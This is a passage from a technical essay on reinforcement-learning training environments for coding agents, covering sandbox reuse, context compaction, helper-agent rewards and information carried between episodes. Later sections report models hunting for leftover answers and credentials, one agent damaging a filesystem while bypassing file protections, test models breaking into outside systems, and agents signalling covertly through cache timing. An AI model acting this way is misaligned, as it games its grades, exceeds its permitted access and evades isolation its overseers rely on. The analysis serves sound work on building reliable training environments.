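Sandman's check therefore covers more than the repository. When it creates a sandbox, it records the installed packages, parts of the system and home directories, environment variables, time zone and running processes. After grading, it restores that state or deletes the sandbox. It reuses a sandbox at most eight times, and retires one earlier if its verdict on a patch differs from a previous verdict on the same patch.

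Yan and colleagues ran 787 gradings on 86 tasks under each of three procedures, sometimes planting leftovers from a supposed earlier user. Resetting only the repository produced 64 wrong outcomes, including all 60 that followed planted leftovers. The fuller check produced none. The experiment shows that contamination can change grades and that the fuller check catches the kinds tested, but it doesn't show how often real patches would cause trouble, because the researchers chose the leftovers.

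The best evidence for that is how often the check ruled out reusing a sandbox. On SWE-bench Verified, it did so in only 8 of 64,199 cases. On SWE-Gym, another collection of Python repository tasks, it did so in 593 of 2,505 (23.7%), mostly because gradings had rebuilt files or changed package records. Both collections consist of similar-looking bug fixes, so a laboratory that found reuse safe on one could easily be wrong to assume it is safe on the other.

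By default, the check does not cover shared memory or installed files more than two directories deep. It also works only if the sandbox was sound to begin with. In one case, a sandbox with an unexplained fault was reused three times and produced four incorrect scores of zero. Restoring its original state could not have helped, because the fault was there from the start.

With reused grading sandboxes, unlike the other kinds of persistence, the next user is normally another attempt at the same task, because Sandman reserves each sandbox for a particular image and commit, and each of Amazon's tasks has its own image. The two attempts may even belong to the same group of eight. In that case, something the first patch leaves behind can affect the second patch's grade, and GRPO compares the two grades.

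Because each attempt is scored relative to the group's average, it would gain by making the next one fail and lose by helping it. Suppose four of eight attempts should pass, which gives each of them an advantage of +1. If one passing patch leaves something behind that makes another fail, only three pass, and the advantage of each rises to +1.29. A later grade would then increase the reward for an earlier action, even though the two attempts are supposed to be independent.

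Nothing in Amazon's results suggests that a model learned to do this. To learn it, a model would have to come across the behaviour by chance, get past the check and be graded before another member of its group. The example shows why resets matter even when a model can't gain in one attempt from helping later ones. Sharing a machine can create an incentive for a model to interfere with other attempts, and resetting only the repository would do little to stop it.

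### How much reuse would save

Laboratories might be tempted to reuse machines anyway if creating new ones were expensive. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compares containers, hosted sandboxes and cloud virtual machines on identical scripted tasks. The fastest and slowest options differed by 19 seconds for an attempt with 150 actions, or 5,316 hours of machine time over a million attempts. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, so they have an interest in showing that the choice matters, though the arithmetic is simple.

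Graviet and colleagues recommend keeping sandboxes ready with the right repository and dependencies already loaded. If engineers prepare these dependencies, every attempt at a task gets the same head start. A cache left by whichever agent last used the machine would give some attempts a finished build and others none, so their grades would partly reflect luck. Graviet and colleagues also list keeping one attempt from contaminating another among the requirements for such a system.

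The potential savings at Amazon look small. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs in three of their campaigns. Waiting for an agent's sandbox took at most 0.9% of the time on training's critical path, and waiting for a fresh grading sandbox took 4.5–6.8%.

Checked reuse reduced the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29% compared with a pool of single-use sandboxes prepared in advance. But reused sandboxes sat idle between jobs, and when the researchers replayed eight recorded workloads, creating each grading sandbox on demand used the least sandbox time. In a larger experiment with six pairs of runs, a package that included checked reuse ended 2.3 percentage points lower on held-out tasks. The package also changed the training tasks and the authentication, so reuse may not have caused the lower score.

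Given these results, Amazon has little reason to let agents reuse machines that other agents have already used. Reuse could make more sense for tasks that need an hour of setup, although starting from a prepared snapshot would save most of that hour without letting one agent's work affect another's grade.

### What the closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI has published more about its training environments since July 2026, when it disclosed that models it was testing had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the new information concerns security. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It now requires stronger isolation wherever its systems run code written by a model, and has removed shared services that might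 be vulnerable. The post gives no episode lengths, sandbox lifetimes or rules for resets.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's layers of isolation. Models train in sandboxes with restricted privileges, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and a network barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

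In its account of the incident, OpenAI says that its agents are meant to remain isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. In some samples, a model can delegate work to other agents, which can communicate among themselves. At the time, OpenAI also gave models access to an internal service that supplied software packages. Deleting an agent's sandbox would not affect a service that runs elsewhere, so whether anything could carry over through it would depend on what agents could change there.

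The live internet poses a similar problem because text that an agent posts on a public website stays there after its sandbox is gone. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live access. Agents still have browsers, computer-use tools and code environments, but they browse a stored collection of web pages, and only authorized agents may communicate. OpenAI's test agents still found a way to signal to one another through the timing of a processor's cache, which shows how hard it is to separate programs that share hardware. The company has added checks for such attempts.

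OpenAI has also failed to keep one agent's work separate from the next. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one testing run, a model found and used credentials left over from earlier agent activity. A policy of isolating agents is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of what its models encounter.

Less of this information concerns Anthropic. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Limiting access closes one route for information to pass between episodes, but the article doesn't show whether Anthropic deletes every sandbox after an attempt. None of these statements describes resets at Google.

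### Can DeepSeek and Amazon stand in for them?

The closed laboratories probably also start each attempt from a clean state, at least for most tasks. DeepSeek, Amazon and Moonshot built different platforms, but all keep attempts separate and have the same reason to, since leftovers would distort the grades. That reason would also apply at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whatever update rule they use. OpenAI's stated policy of isolating agents from one another is consistent with this, although isolation isn't quite the same as deleting everything between episodes.

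The numbers are much less likely to apply to other laboratories. DeepSeek's 17-minute median reflects its mixture of tasks and the speed of its models in early 2026. Another laboratory could have a median of five minutes or two hours and still reset every sandbox. Even a single company may not have one typical figure. InfoCom quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the company's training environments, so time limits could easily differ and mistakes could occasionally occur.

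The published accounts give the least information about unusual cases, which matter most here. A laboratory might reset 99% of its environments and still run a few in which agents keep notes, manage a shared budget or return to the same project. DeepSeek's lifetime distribution and OpenAI's description of most settings would not rule that out. A very long sandbox lifetime would not confirm it either, because a task that takes a skilled person a day may keep one sandbox open for many hours and still end in a single grade.

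## Longer episodes with summaries, helper agents and budgets, 2025–2026

A sandbox can stay open for many hours, but the model's context window holds only a limited amount of text. On a long task, commands and their results fill the window before the work is finished. Compaction replaces most of the history with a summary so the model can continue in the same sandbox.

Files stay on disk after the context is summarized, but the model may no longer know about them. If an agent spends 20 turns building a test program and then leaves it out of the summary, it may well write the program again. In a long episode, the quality of the summaries therefore affects how much use the agent gets from its earlier work.

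### One grade for several contexts

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe how to train a model on episodes like this. They are at Tsinghua University, and three of them did the work as interns at Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. In their system, compaction starts when

$$C - |h_t| < T_{\text{comp}}$$

where $C$ is the context budget, $|h_t|$ is the length of the history so far, and $T_{\text{comp}}$ is a threshold of 10,240 tokens. The software then asks the model to write down what it needs to continue, including the goal, the actions it has completed, unresolved errors and plausible next steps. The new context normally contains this summary and the last two turns in full. An episode can include three compactions, so a model with an 80,000-token window can fill up to four windows in one attempt.

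For training, the trainer splits the rollout into segments, some containing ordinary work and others a summary, because the model wrote each one while reading a different context. All the segments share the final reward, which depends only on whether the attempt solved the task. Li and colleagues chose not to score the summaries separately, since a hand-designed measure might miss details that turn out to matter. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode covers all the context windows, even though each new window starts without most of the history.

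GRPO would give every token in every segment the same advantage. Li and colleagues went back to PPO, an older method in which a second model predicts how much reward to expect at each point. One reason was that long attempts finish at very different times, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. They also multiply the advantages in segment $s$ by

$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}$$

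where $N_{>s}$ is the number of trained tokens in all later segments, $\gamma$ is 1, and $\lambda$ is slightly less than 1. Without this factor, the calculation would place the final reward at the end of every segment, as if an early summary had come just before the task was solved.

They set $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the response length. For a summary at the end of the first of four equally long segments, the update is multiplied by about 0.61 if $l$ is the length of the whole rollout, or about 0.14 if it is the length of one segment. Both factors shrink the update without reversing it, so training still reinforces a helpful early summary, though less strongly than a late one.

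### Training with and without the summaries

Li and colleagues trained two models, GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, and a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion. They tested them on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three test runs:

| Training and testing | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
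|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, tested without compaction | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| Starting model, tested with compaction | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, tested without compaction | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, tested with compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, summary tokens left out of the update | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
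| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

The last two rows are the most useful for deciding whether a summary can be an asset. In both, the model trained on episodes that included compaction, and its summaries affected whether it succeeded. In the fifth row, however, the update excluded the summary tokens, so it didn't directly reinforce good summaries. Including those tokens added 1.5 and 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8 and 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench.

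The SWE-bench gains are only three or four tasks out of 200, so they would not be convincing alone, but the Terminal-Bench gains are larger. Repeating the tests measures only how much one trained model's score varies, and a second training run could give different results.

The summaries grew longer and more detailed when training included them and shorter when it didn't, which supports the same conclusion. The fully trained Air model also needed fewer compactions and tool calls than the version with untrained summaries, as one would expect if better summaries kept it from having to rediscover information.

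In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and had other models write its summaries. The agent solved 50.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with its own summaries, 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B. It needed only about one summary per attempt, so having Qwen3.5-27B write that summary raised the success rate by about five percentage points. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the better summary raises the expected reward by about 0.05. It uses a few more tokens, which matter only if they push the attempt over a limit.

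In Li and colleagues' tests, a longer context window did not do as well as compaction. The Air model solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks when they trained it with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, compared with 66.4% for CompactionRL with 80,000-token windows. But the CompactionRL model solved only 61.8% when they tested it with a single 160,000-token window, so some of what it learned seems to be specific to working from summaries.

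The method of assigning credit also mattered. A GRPO-based method that gave every segment the same advantage raised the Air model's SWE-bench score from 59.8% to only 61.8% and left its Terminal-Bench score unchanged. CompactionRL without the correction for later segments reached 63.0% on SWE-bench and 22.5% on Terminal-Bench. Uniform credit can reward an early note, but on these results it is a rather weak way to teach a model to write one.

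A summary therefore meets the condition for an asset within one episode. The model uses tokens to write it, later turns use it, and training reinforces those tokens according to the final grade. The summary disappears with the rest of the context when the episode ends. Z.AI used CompactionRL in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

### Choosing when to summarize

Compaction at a fixed length may interrupt an agent halfway through an investigation. In *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead chooses when to compact. It can call a `compact()` action whenever it has finished a stage of the work, for example after locating a bug and before starting on the fix.

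The base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, rarely did this, even when the prompt included rules for it. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost nothing to strengthen, so the researchers first taught the model by example. As the model worked on 379 tasks, GPT-5.5-Codex reviewed its actions and replaced bad ones before they ran. GPT-5.5-Codex could request a summary at a better moment, add a missing file name to a summary, or stop the model from repeating a search whose result was already in its notes. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,052 of these corrected attempts.

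They then used GRPO with eight attempts per task and a reward of 1 or 0 for the final patch. Every segment of an attempt, including the decision to compact, the summary and the work that followed, received the same advantage. There was no bonus for compacting. Attempts could last at most 50 steps and 32,000 tokens, so the model was learning to compact in fairly short episodes.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
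|---|---|---|
| Base model with full history | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Compaction at a fixed length, untrained | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL on the same base model | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| SelfCompact, which uses a written guide to timing | 31.7% | 20.6% |
| SWE-Compressor, fine-tuned on inserted summaries | 31.0% | 20.1% |
| AutoCompact after fine-tuning only | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact after reinforcement learning | 39.6% | 24.5% |

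AutoCompact's lead over CompactionRL is hard to interpret because the fixed-length methods had to compact at 16,000 tokens, while AutoCompact had a 256,000-token window. AutoCompact improved by 9.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, and 7.4 of those points came from the reinforcement-learning stage, which trained coding and compaction together. The table has no model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without compaction.

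Zhang and colleagues partly address this by running the trained model and ignoring its requests to compact, so it always saw the full history. It solved fewer tasks this way, especially when it had little money to spend on each one. The summaries therefore helped the trained model, but the test can't show how much of the training gain came from learning to write them.

Compacting helped even when the full history would have fit in the context window. In the 256,000-token tests, no attempt grew long enough to force a summary, yet the fine-tuned model beat the base model at every spending limit from $0.10 to $4.00 per task. The researchers think that old hypotheses, failed attempts and long command outputs distract a model. If so, an agent can earn more reward by discarding some of its history than by keeping all of it.

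### What the laboratories claim about their own models

Cursor gives the clearest account of compaction training in a commercial product. As described earlier, it applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries. Cassano and Rush add in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the condensed context also lists the state of the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. The model gets scratch space to think about what to keep before it writes each summary.

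Cursor compared Composer's trained summaries with those produced by a carefully written prompt thousands of tokens long. The trained summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the prompted ones averaged more than 5,000, and they halved the error that compaction caused on Cursor's internal benchmark. The result held whether the model summarized at 40,000 or at 80,000 tokens. Unlike the CompactionRL ablation, this comparison changes the prompt along with the training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the summary.

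Training made summaries longer in CompactionRL, while Cursor's summaries were much shorter than its baseline's. Cursor used a length penalty, whereas Li and colleagues rewarded only task success, and this might explain part of the difference. Cursor's baseline prompt also asked for very detailed summaries, which might explain part of it too.

Cassano and Rush publish one of Composer's summaries from a test in which an early version had to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor. Over 170 turns, the model wrote its own small C library, because the standard one used the wrong system-call numbers for the simulator. The summary compresses more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000 and records where the custom library is, which compiler settings stopped a crash, and what still doesn't work. Without it, the model could easily have gone back to the standard library and hit the same problem.

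The same model reads the summary and continues the same task, although the summary's to-do list is addressed to "the next assistant". When this happens in training, the model learns to write a good summary because its own grade depends on it.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also mentions unwanted notes. During training, the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor sometimes adds rewards to deal with such behaviour, and it penalizes the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. A to-do list uses a tool call and helps only if the agent later acts on it. Cursor also trains on attempts that exceed the maximum length, so an agent can lose reward by running too long.

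Cursor seems to have kept this approach. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the company followed the Composer 2 recipe for Composer 2.5. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) describes an addition to the recipe. When the model makes a mistake partway through a long attempt, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point and trains the model towards what it would have written with the hint. This corrects a single turn without relying on the final grade. The same technique could teach an agent to save a result it will need later, but the published example covers only the call to a missing tool.

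OpenAI makes similar claims with far less detail. Its announcement, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), calls the model the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". It says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task and worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The announcement doesn't describe the reward or how training assigns credit to the summaries.

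OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* describes GPT-5.4 as the "first mainline model trained to support compaction", which suggests that this training had moved from the specialist coding models to the general ones. OpenAI says in a guide to building with GPT-5.6 that it trained that model "end-to-end" with compaction, reasoning that persists across turns, and the coordination of several agents.

These claims make it very likely that OpenAI's training included text written from compacted contexts. They fit both Cursor's method, in which the summary is rewarded based on the final grade, and fine-tuning on good examples, as in AutoCompact's first stage, where the note is not rewarded for later success. "End-to-end" suggests Cursor's method, but OpenAI could mean several things by it.

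Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the summaries either. OpenAI (2025) says in a developer guide that its compaction service returns encrypted items meant for continuing the work, not for inspection, so developers can't see whether the model kept a file path, a plan or something else.

Anthropic also uses compaction, at least in tests. For one web-search benchmark, Moonshot copied the strategy described in Anthropic's Claude model cards and compacted the context at 300,000 tokens. *Kimi K3* scored 91.2 with this strategy and 90.4 with a million-token window and no compaction, so a good summary can preserve nearly everything these tasks need. None of this shows whether Anthropic or Google rewards summaries in training.

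### Keeping the reasoning from earlier requests

If the context window is large enough, a developer can keep the model's reasoning in context instead of summarizing it. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept its reasoning while it called tools but discarded it whenever the user sent a new message, so the model had to work out again where it had got to. *DeepSeek-V4* has a million-token window and keeps all of its reasoning throughout a conversation that involves tools, even when the user sends a new message. In ordinary chat, it still discards the reasoning from earlier turns.

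This works only if the software recognizes the conversation as one with tools. Some agent programs pass the results of commands back to the model as if the user had typed them, and DeepSeek warns that these programs may not benefit. It recommends using the model without its thinking mode in such programs.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a bug, then to fix it, then to check the rest of the code for similar bugs. While finding the first bug, the agent also works out how the whole module handles errors. This analysis uses tokens and takes up part of the context window, but it could save work on the third request because the reasoning stays available until the conversation ends. Training would reward the early analysis if DeepSeek gives one final grade for all three requests, but not if it grades each request separately and applies each grade only to that request's tokens.

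Moonshot trained *Kimi K3* with its earlier thinking preserved, and warns that the model's output can become unstable if the surrounding program doesn't pass that thinking back. This suggests that the model depends on its earlier reasoning, although the instability might instead come from the unfamiliar format of the input.

Keeping earlier reasoning can improve results greatly. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when the test removed that reasoning after every move. Because the player has to discover the rules, an early conclusion about how something works can help on every later move. These were test scores, but in a training episode built the same way, the tokens the model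 used to work out the rules would easily meet the condition for an asset.

### Launching helper agents

Some models can also divide a task among helpers. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Agent Swarm, in which a main agent, the orchestrator, creates subagents and gives each one part of the work. The subagents run at the same time and report back. If the task is to gather facts from many websites, each subagent might search a few of the sites.

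Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their reports like any other tool output. The company chose this design because an answer can be right even though one subagent did badly, or wrong even though most did well, so the final grade is a poor measure of each subagent's performance. Freezing the subagents reduces the problem to whether the orchestrator divided the work sensibly.

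The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Moonshot added it because an orchestrator can otherwise learn to do everything alone and never discover that subagents are useful. But this reward can lead the orchestrator to create many subagents without meaningfully dividing the work, so the middle term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the task.

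$r_{\text{parallel}}$ is an unusually direct incentive to gather a resource, because it rewards the model as soon as it creates a helper agent. A helper script increases the reward only through what it later contributes to the grade. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result. Even without the direct reward, a habit of launching too many helpers would disappear only if something penalized it.

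The step limit does little to make it costly. Moonshot counts "critical steps", adding up for each stage $t$ the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

Suppose a task requires looking up 24 sources, each of which takes five steps, and the limit is 60 critical steps. Launching the helpers takes one step and combining their findings takes another.

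| Division of the work | Critical steps | Total steps | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator alone | 120 | 120 | no |
| Six helpers with four sources each | 22 | 122 | yes |
| Six helpers, one with 14 sources and five with two | 72 | 122 | no |
| Six helpers with four sources each, plus six duplicating their work | 22 | 242 | yes |

The limit gives the orchestrator a strong incentive to use helpers and divide the work evenly. The six duplicates don't count against the limit, although they nearly double the computation. An orchestrator trained this way learns to save time, but it would learn to save computation only if the reward separately penalized its use.

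Moonshot chose tasks where helpers are an advantage, including broad searches, long documents and large numbers of downloads. A single agent would struggle to finish these within its step and tool-call limits. The prompts don't tell the model to use helpers. In the earlier ten-fix example, the helper script was useful only within a narrow range of turn limits, and Moonshot deliberately put many tasks in the equivalent range.

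Accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel both rose during training. This is consistent with the model learning when helpers are useful, but $r_{\text{parallel}}$ would have increased their number at first even if they contributed nothing. The test results on broad searches are better evidence, because Agent Swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the F1 score, which combines the completeness and accuracy of the items found, from 72.8% to 79.0%.

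The orchestrator takes a step to launch a helper, then waits for the slowest helper to finish. It can use a helper's report to put together its answer as long as the report stays in its context. This training doesn't change the helpers' weights, so what they find in one episode doesn't make them better helpers in the next.

OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide describes a comparable feature, in which a root agent can create a tree of subagents, all using the same model and tools, and then combines their answers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to coordinate agents in this way, but its description of the deployed feature doesn't show whether training also rewarded the subagents or ever rewarded the root agent simply for creating them.

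### Hours of computing in machine-learning tasks

Time and computing power matter most when the agent's own programs are slow. In a machine-learning engineering task, the agent receives a dataset and a goal, writes code that trains a predictive model, looks at the results and tries again. A verifier scores its final predictions on hidden data. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, Meta, 2026) reports an average of nearly 200 seconds per run on standard tasks of this kind. Earlier projects often allowed an agent up to 24 hours per task.

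That means reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing time. With eight attempts at a task and 30 runs in each, 200-second runs take more than 13 hours of computing per group. Zhou and colleagues had language models generate small versions of real tasks, with only 50 to 200 data samples each. This cut the average run to under 15 seconds, or about an hour for the same group. They also replaced the sparse final reward with rewards for reaching milestones set by the scores of baseline methods, so an attempt could receive some reward without producing an excellent model.

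The agent can't add to its allowance of time or steps, but it can use some of it on work that makes the rest more productive. Suppose it has 24 hours, and each experiment needs two hours to prepare the data and two hours to train a model. The agent can run six experiments if it prepares the data every time, or 11 if it saves the prepared data the first time and reuses it. If more experiments lead to a better score, the saved data is an asset that takes only a little code and disk space. It lasts until the sandbox is deleted, and any unused hours are lost too.

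The small tasks make training practical, but they also remove much of the incentive to be careful with computing time. When a run takes 15 seconds, saving the prepared data gains only a few seconds, which doesn't help when the limit is on the number of steps. Writing the code to save the data might even use up a step. Testing a program on a small sample first is sensible before a two-hour run on a large dataset, but pointless with 200 samples.

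The trained models still did better than models with supervised fine-tuning alone on a smaller version of MLE-bench, which uses real data-science competitions. Their medal rate was 20.3% to 66.9% higher in relative terms. The training evidently taught useful engineering skills, but these results don't show whether the models had learned to manage a long time budget.

The longest published budgets tend to come from tests. Moonshot gave *Kimi K3* and its competitors up to 24 hours in identical sandboxes to speed up GPU programs, and showed K3 designing a chip in a single 48-hour run. An agent could save many hours in such a test by building a good measuring tool at the start. Training on episodes of the same length would reward that preparation, provided the grade depended on what the agent achieved in the time it saved.

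### Cash balances

In the AutoCompact tests, the agent had a budget that it used up as it generated text. It could not earn more or exchange what was left for anything else. Money differs from this budget, and from a script or a set of prepared data, because an agent can exchange it for many other things.

A simulated business could offer both. The agent might start with some cash, buy goods or equipment, sell to customers and receive a score based on its final balance. It is unclear whether any developer trains models on such simulations or only tests them. DeepSeek, Amazon, Z.AI, Cursor and Meta describe training mainly on mathematics, code, terminal work and machine learning, so there is no reason to assume from their descriptions that models routinely learn to build up a balance.

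The effect of such training would depend on the scoring rule. Suppose an agent starts with $500 and has 30 days. A machine costs $100, earns $8 a day and is worth nothing at the end. With $d$ days left, buying one changes the final balance by

$$8d - 100$$

dollars, so the purchase pays if at least 13 days remain. If the score is the final balance, training rewards buying machines early and discourages buying them late. Every extra dollar raises the score, including money that the agent never spends, so accumulation is the goal itself and not just a means to something else.

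If the agent only has to finish with at least $600, buying one machine on the first day is enough, because the agent ends with $640. A second machine would raise the balance to $780 without raising the reward. Depending on the reward, the same simulation could therefore train a model to accumulate as much as possible or to stop once it has enough. In either case, a reset clears the account, and income a machine would have earned on day 31 doesn't count.

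Some published training environments contain shops and long personal histories. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent built simulated personal computers, each belonging to an invented person with a job, contacts and ongoing activities. It added files, messages and database records one simulated day at a time and saved the result after each day, producing 640 saved states. The researchers then trained two Qwen models on tasks that start from these states and can take more than 100 steps. In one task, the agent has to compare surge protectors, put the right one in a shopping cart and message a colleague about it.

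Each episode covers only one task, although the computer's history covers many days. The coding agent builds each new day from the previous saved state, and every reset returns to a saved state, so nothing the model does in training becomes part of the person's history. If the model ordered a spare surge protector for the following week, the order would be gone before the next task began.

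## What has passed from one episode to the next, 2025–2026

A reset undoes an agent's changes to its own sandbox, but it can't remove an answer already in the prepared starting state, and it doesn't affect services that run outside the sandbox. Agents have looked for useful leftover information in both places. Some researchers also carry information between tasks on purpose, and a few reward agents for leaving information for later tasks.

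### Answers that survive a reset

A task based on an old bug needs the repository as it was before the fix. If the builder copies the whole version history, the fix remains as a later commit. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might cheat by checking out these later commits unless the builder scripts the repository carefully. Their interviewees consistently ranked robustness against such shortcuts as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to them over the previous year.

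Resetting the sandbox doesn't remove the history, because every new copy starts with it. Du and colleagues instead hide the history while the agent works and restore it if grading requires it.

DeepSeek's agents searched more widely. According to Huang and colleagues, they looked through the platform's files and communication channels inside their sandboxes for leftover answers. They also used package mirrors and other services outside the sandboxes to find existing versions of the code they were supposed to write. One agent tried to bypass the protection on certain files and damaged the filesystem so badly that it shut down.

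DeepSeek now restricts which platform files an agent's programs can use, even when the programs run with administrator rights. It also gives each sandbox a list of permitted network destinations, which can change between stages of the task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these controls solve only part of the problem.

Most of the leftovers in published accounts have nothing to do with earlier attempts at the task:

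| Leftover | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| A fix in the repository's later history | The repository's developers, and a task builder who kept the full history |
| Reference answers in the starting image | The person or agent who built the environment |
| Answers in the platform's logs | Software that prepares and runs the sandbox |
| Existing code on mirrors or in newer package releases | Programmers outside the laboratory |
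| Credentials that a model used in a testing run at OpenAI | Earlier agents |

Huang and colleagues don't attribute any leftover answer to an earlier agent's attempt at the task. Each DeepSeek sandbox runs its own copy of the program that executes and logs commands, so the logs in a new sandbox shouldn't include another attempt's work, though they could include commands from the sandbox's own setup. The credentials at OpenAI, which Axios reported, are the clearest case of one agent's leftovers reaching another.

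Shared mirrors and caches are harder to classify. A package mirror keeps copies of published software near the training machines and outlives every sandbox that uses it. If agents can only read from the mirror, they get outside programmers' work but can't use it to pass anything to one another. A cache that agents can write to could carry work between them, because the first agent to compile a package might save the result for the others. Du and colleagues avoid this by mounting shared tools read-only and sending temporary files from package installation to in-memory storage that is deleted with the sandbox.

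### Who gets the credit for a leftover

Suppose four attempts at a task receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the passing attempt is 0.75 above it. Now suppose the first attempt leaves a file in a shared cache, and the second passes because it finds that file.

| Attempt | Reward without the file | Difference from mean | Reward with the file | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
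| First, leaves the file | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.50 |
| Second, finds the file | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.50 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |

Finding the file raises the second attempt's advantage (its reward minus the group mean) by 0.75, and leaving it behind lowers the first attempt's by 0.25. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the first attempt's advantage falls from 1.73 to 1. If the file helps the other three attempts pass, all four advantages are zero, and the first attempt receives no credit for solving the problem unaided.

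A failed attempt gains nothing by leaving something useful. If the third attempt had left the file, its difference from the mean would have fallen from −0.25 to −0.50. In a group of $G$ attempts, each extra pass lowers every other attempt's difference from the mean by $1/G$, so the penalty for helping is small in a large group (about 0.016 with 64 attempts).

If the file instead helps an attempt at another task, or at the same task a week later, the first attempt's advantage stays at 0.75, because the two attempts belong to different groups.

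GRPO therefore rewards agents for looking for leftovers but not for leaving them. This fits what happened at DeepSeek, where agents searched for answers and Huang and colleagues report none that planted answers for others. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because engineers who investigate suspicious passes will notice a stolen answer more easily than a stray file that helps another agent later.

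Training could still accidentally strengthen the habit of leaving files. Suppose a model has learned to read a shared notes file and add to it as a single routine. When the notes help it pass, GRPO gives the same credit to the tokens that read the file and the tokens that wrote to it. Writing doesn't affect that attempt's grade, so if the model sometimes reads without writing, it will pass just as often on those attempts, and the undeserved credit for writing should average out. If it nearly always does both, training can't separate them.

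### Choosing between training runs

Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training suggest that selection among whole training runs could favour models that leave things behind for later episodes. In a hypothetical example, two runs each have a cache that survives resets. In the first, the model happens to save compiled dependencies there, and its pass rate rises from 40% to 50% because later attempts can use them. In the second, the model saves nothing and stays at 40%. A laboratory that keeps the higher-scoring run will keep the model with the saving habit, even though no individual update rewarded that habit.

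This works only if each run has its own cache and the laboratory compares the models with those caches still in place. The habit also has to arise in one of the runs by chance or for some other reason, since the updates don't favor it. A single choice between two runs is weak selection, because a better learning rate could easily affect the comparison more than a well-stocked cache.

Choosing between checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in one run) is less likely to favour the habit. A late checkpoint can use whatever earlier versions left in the cache, so it may score well without adding anything. To favour checkpoints that leave useful things behind, a laboratory would have to start each one in its own empty workspace and have it work through several tasks there. Some memory researchers do something close to this.

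### Grading a whole sequence

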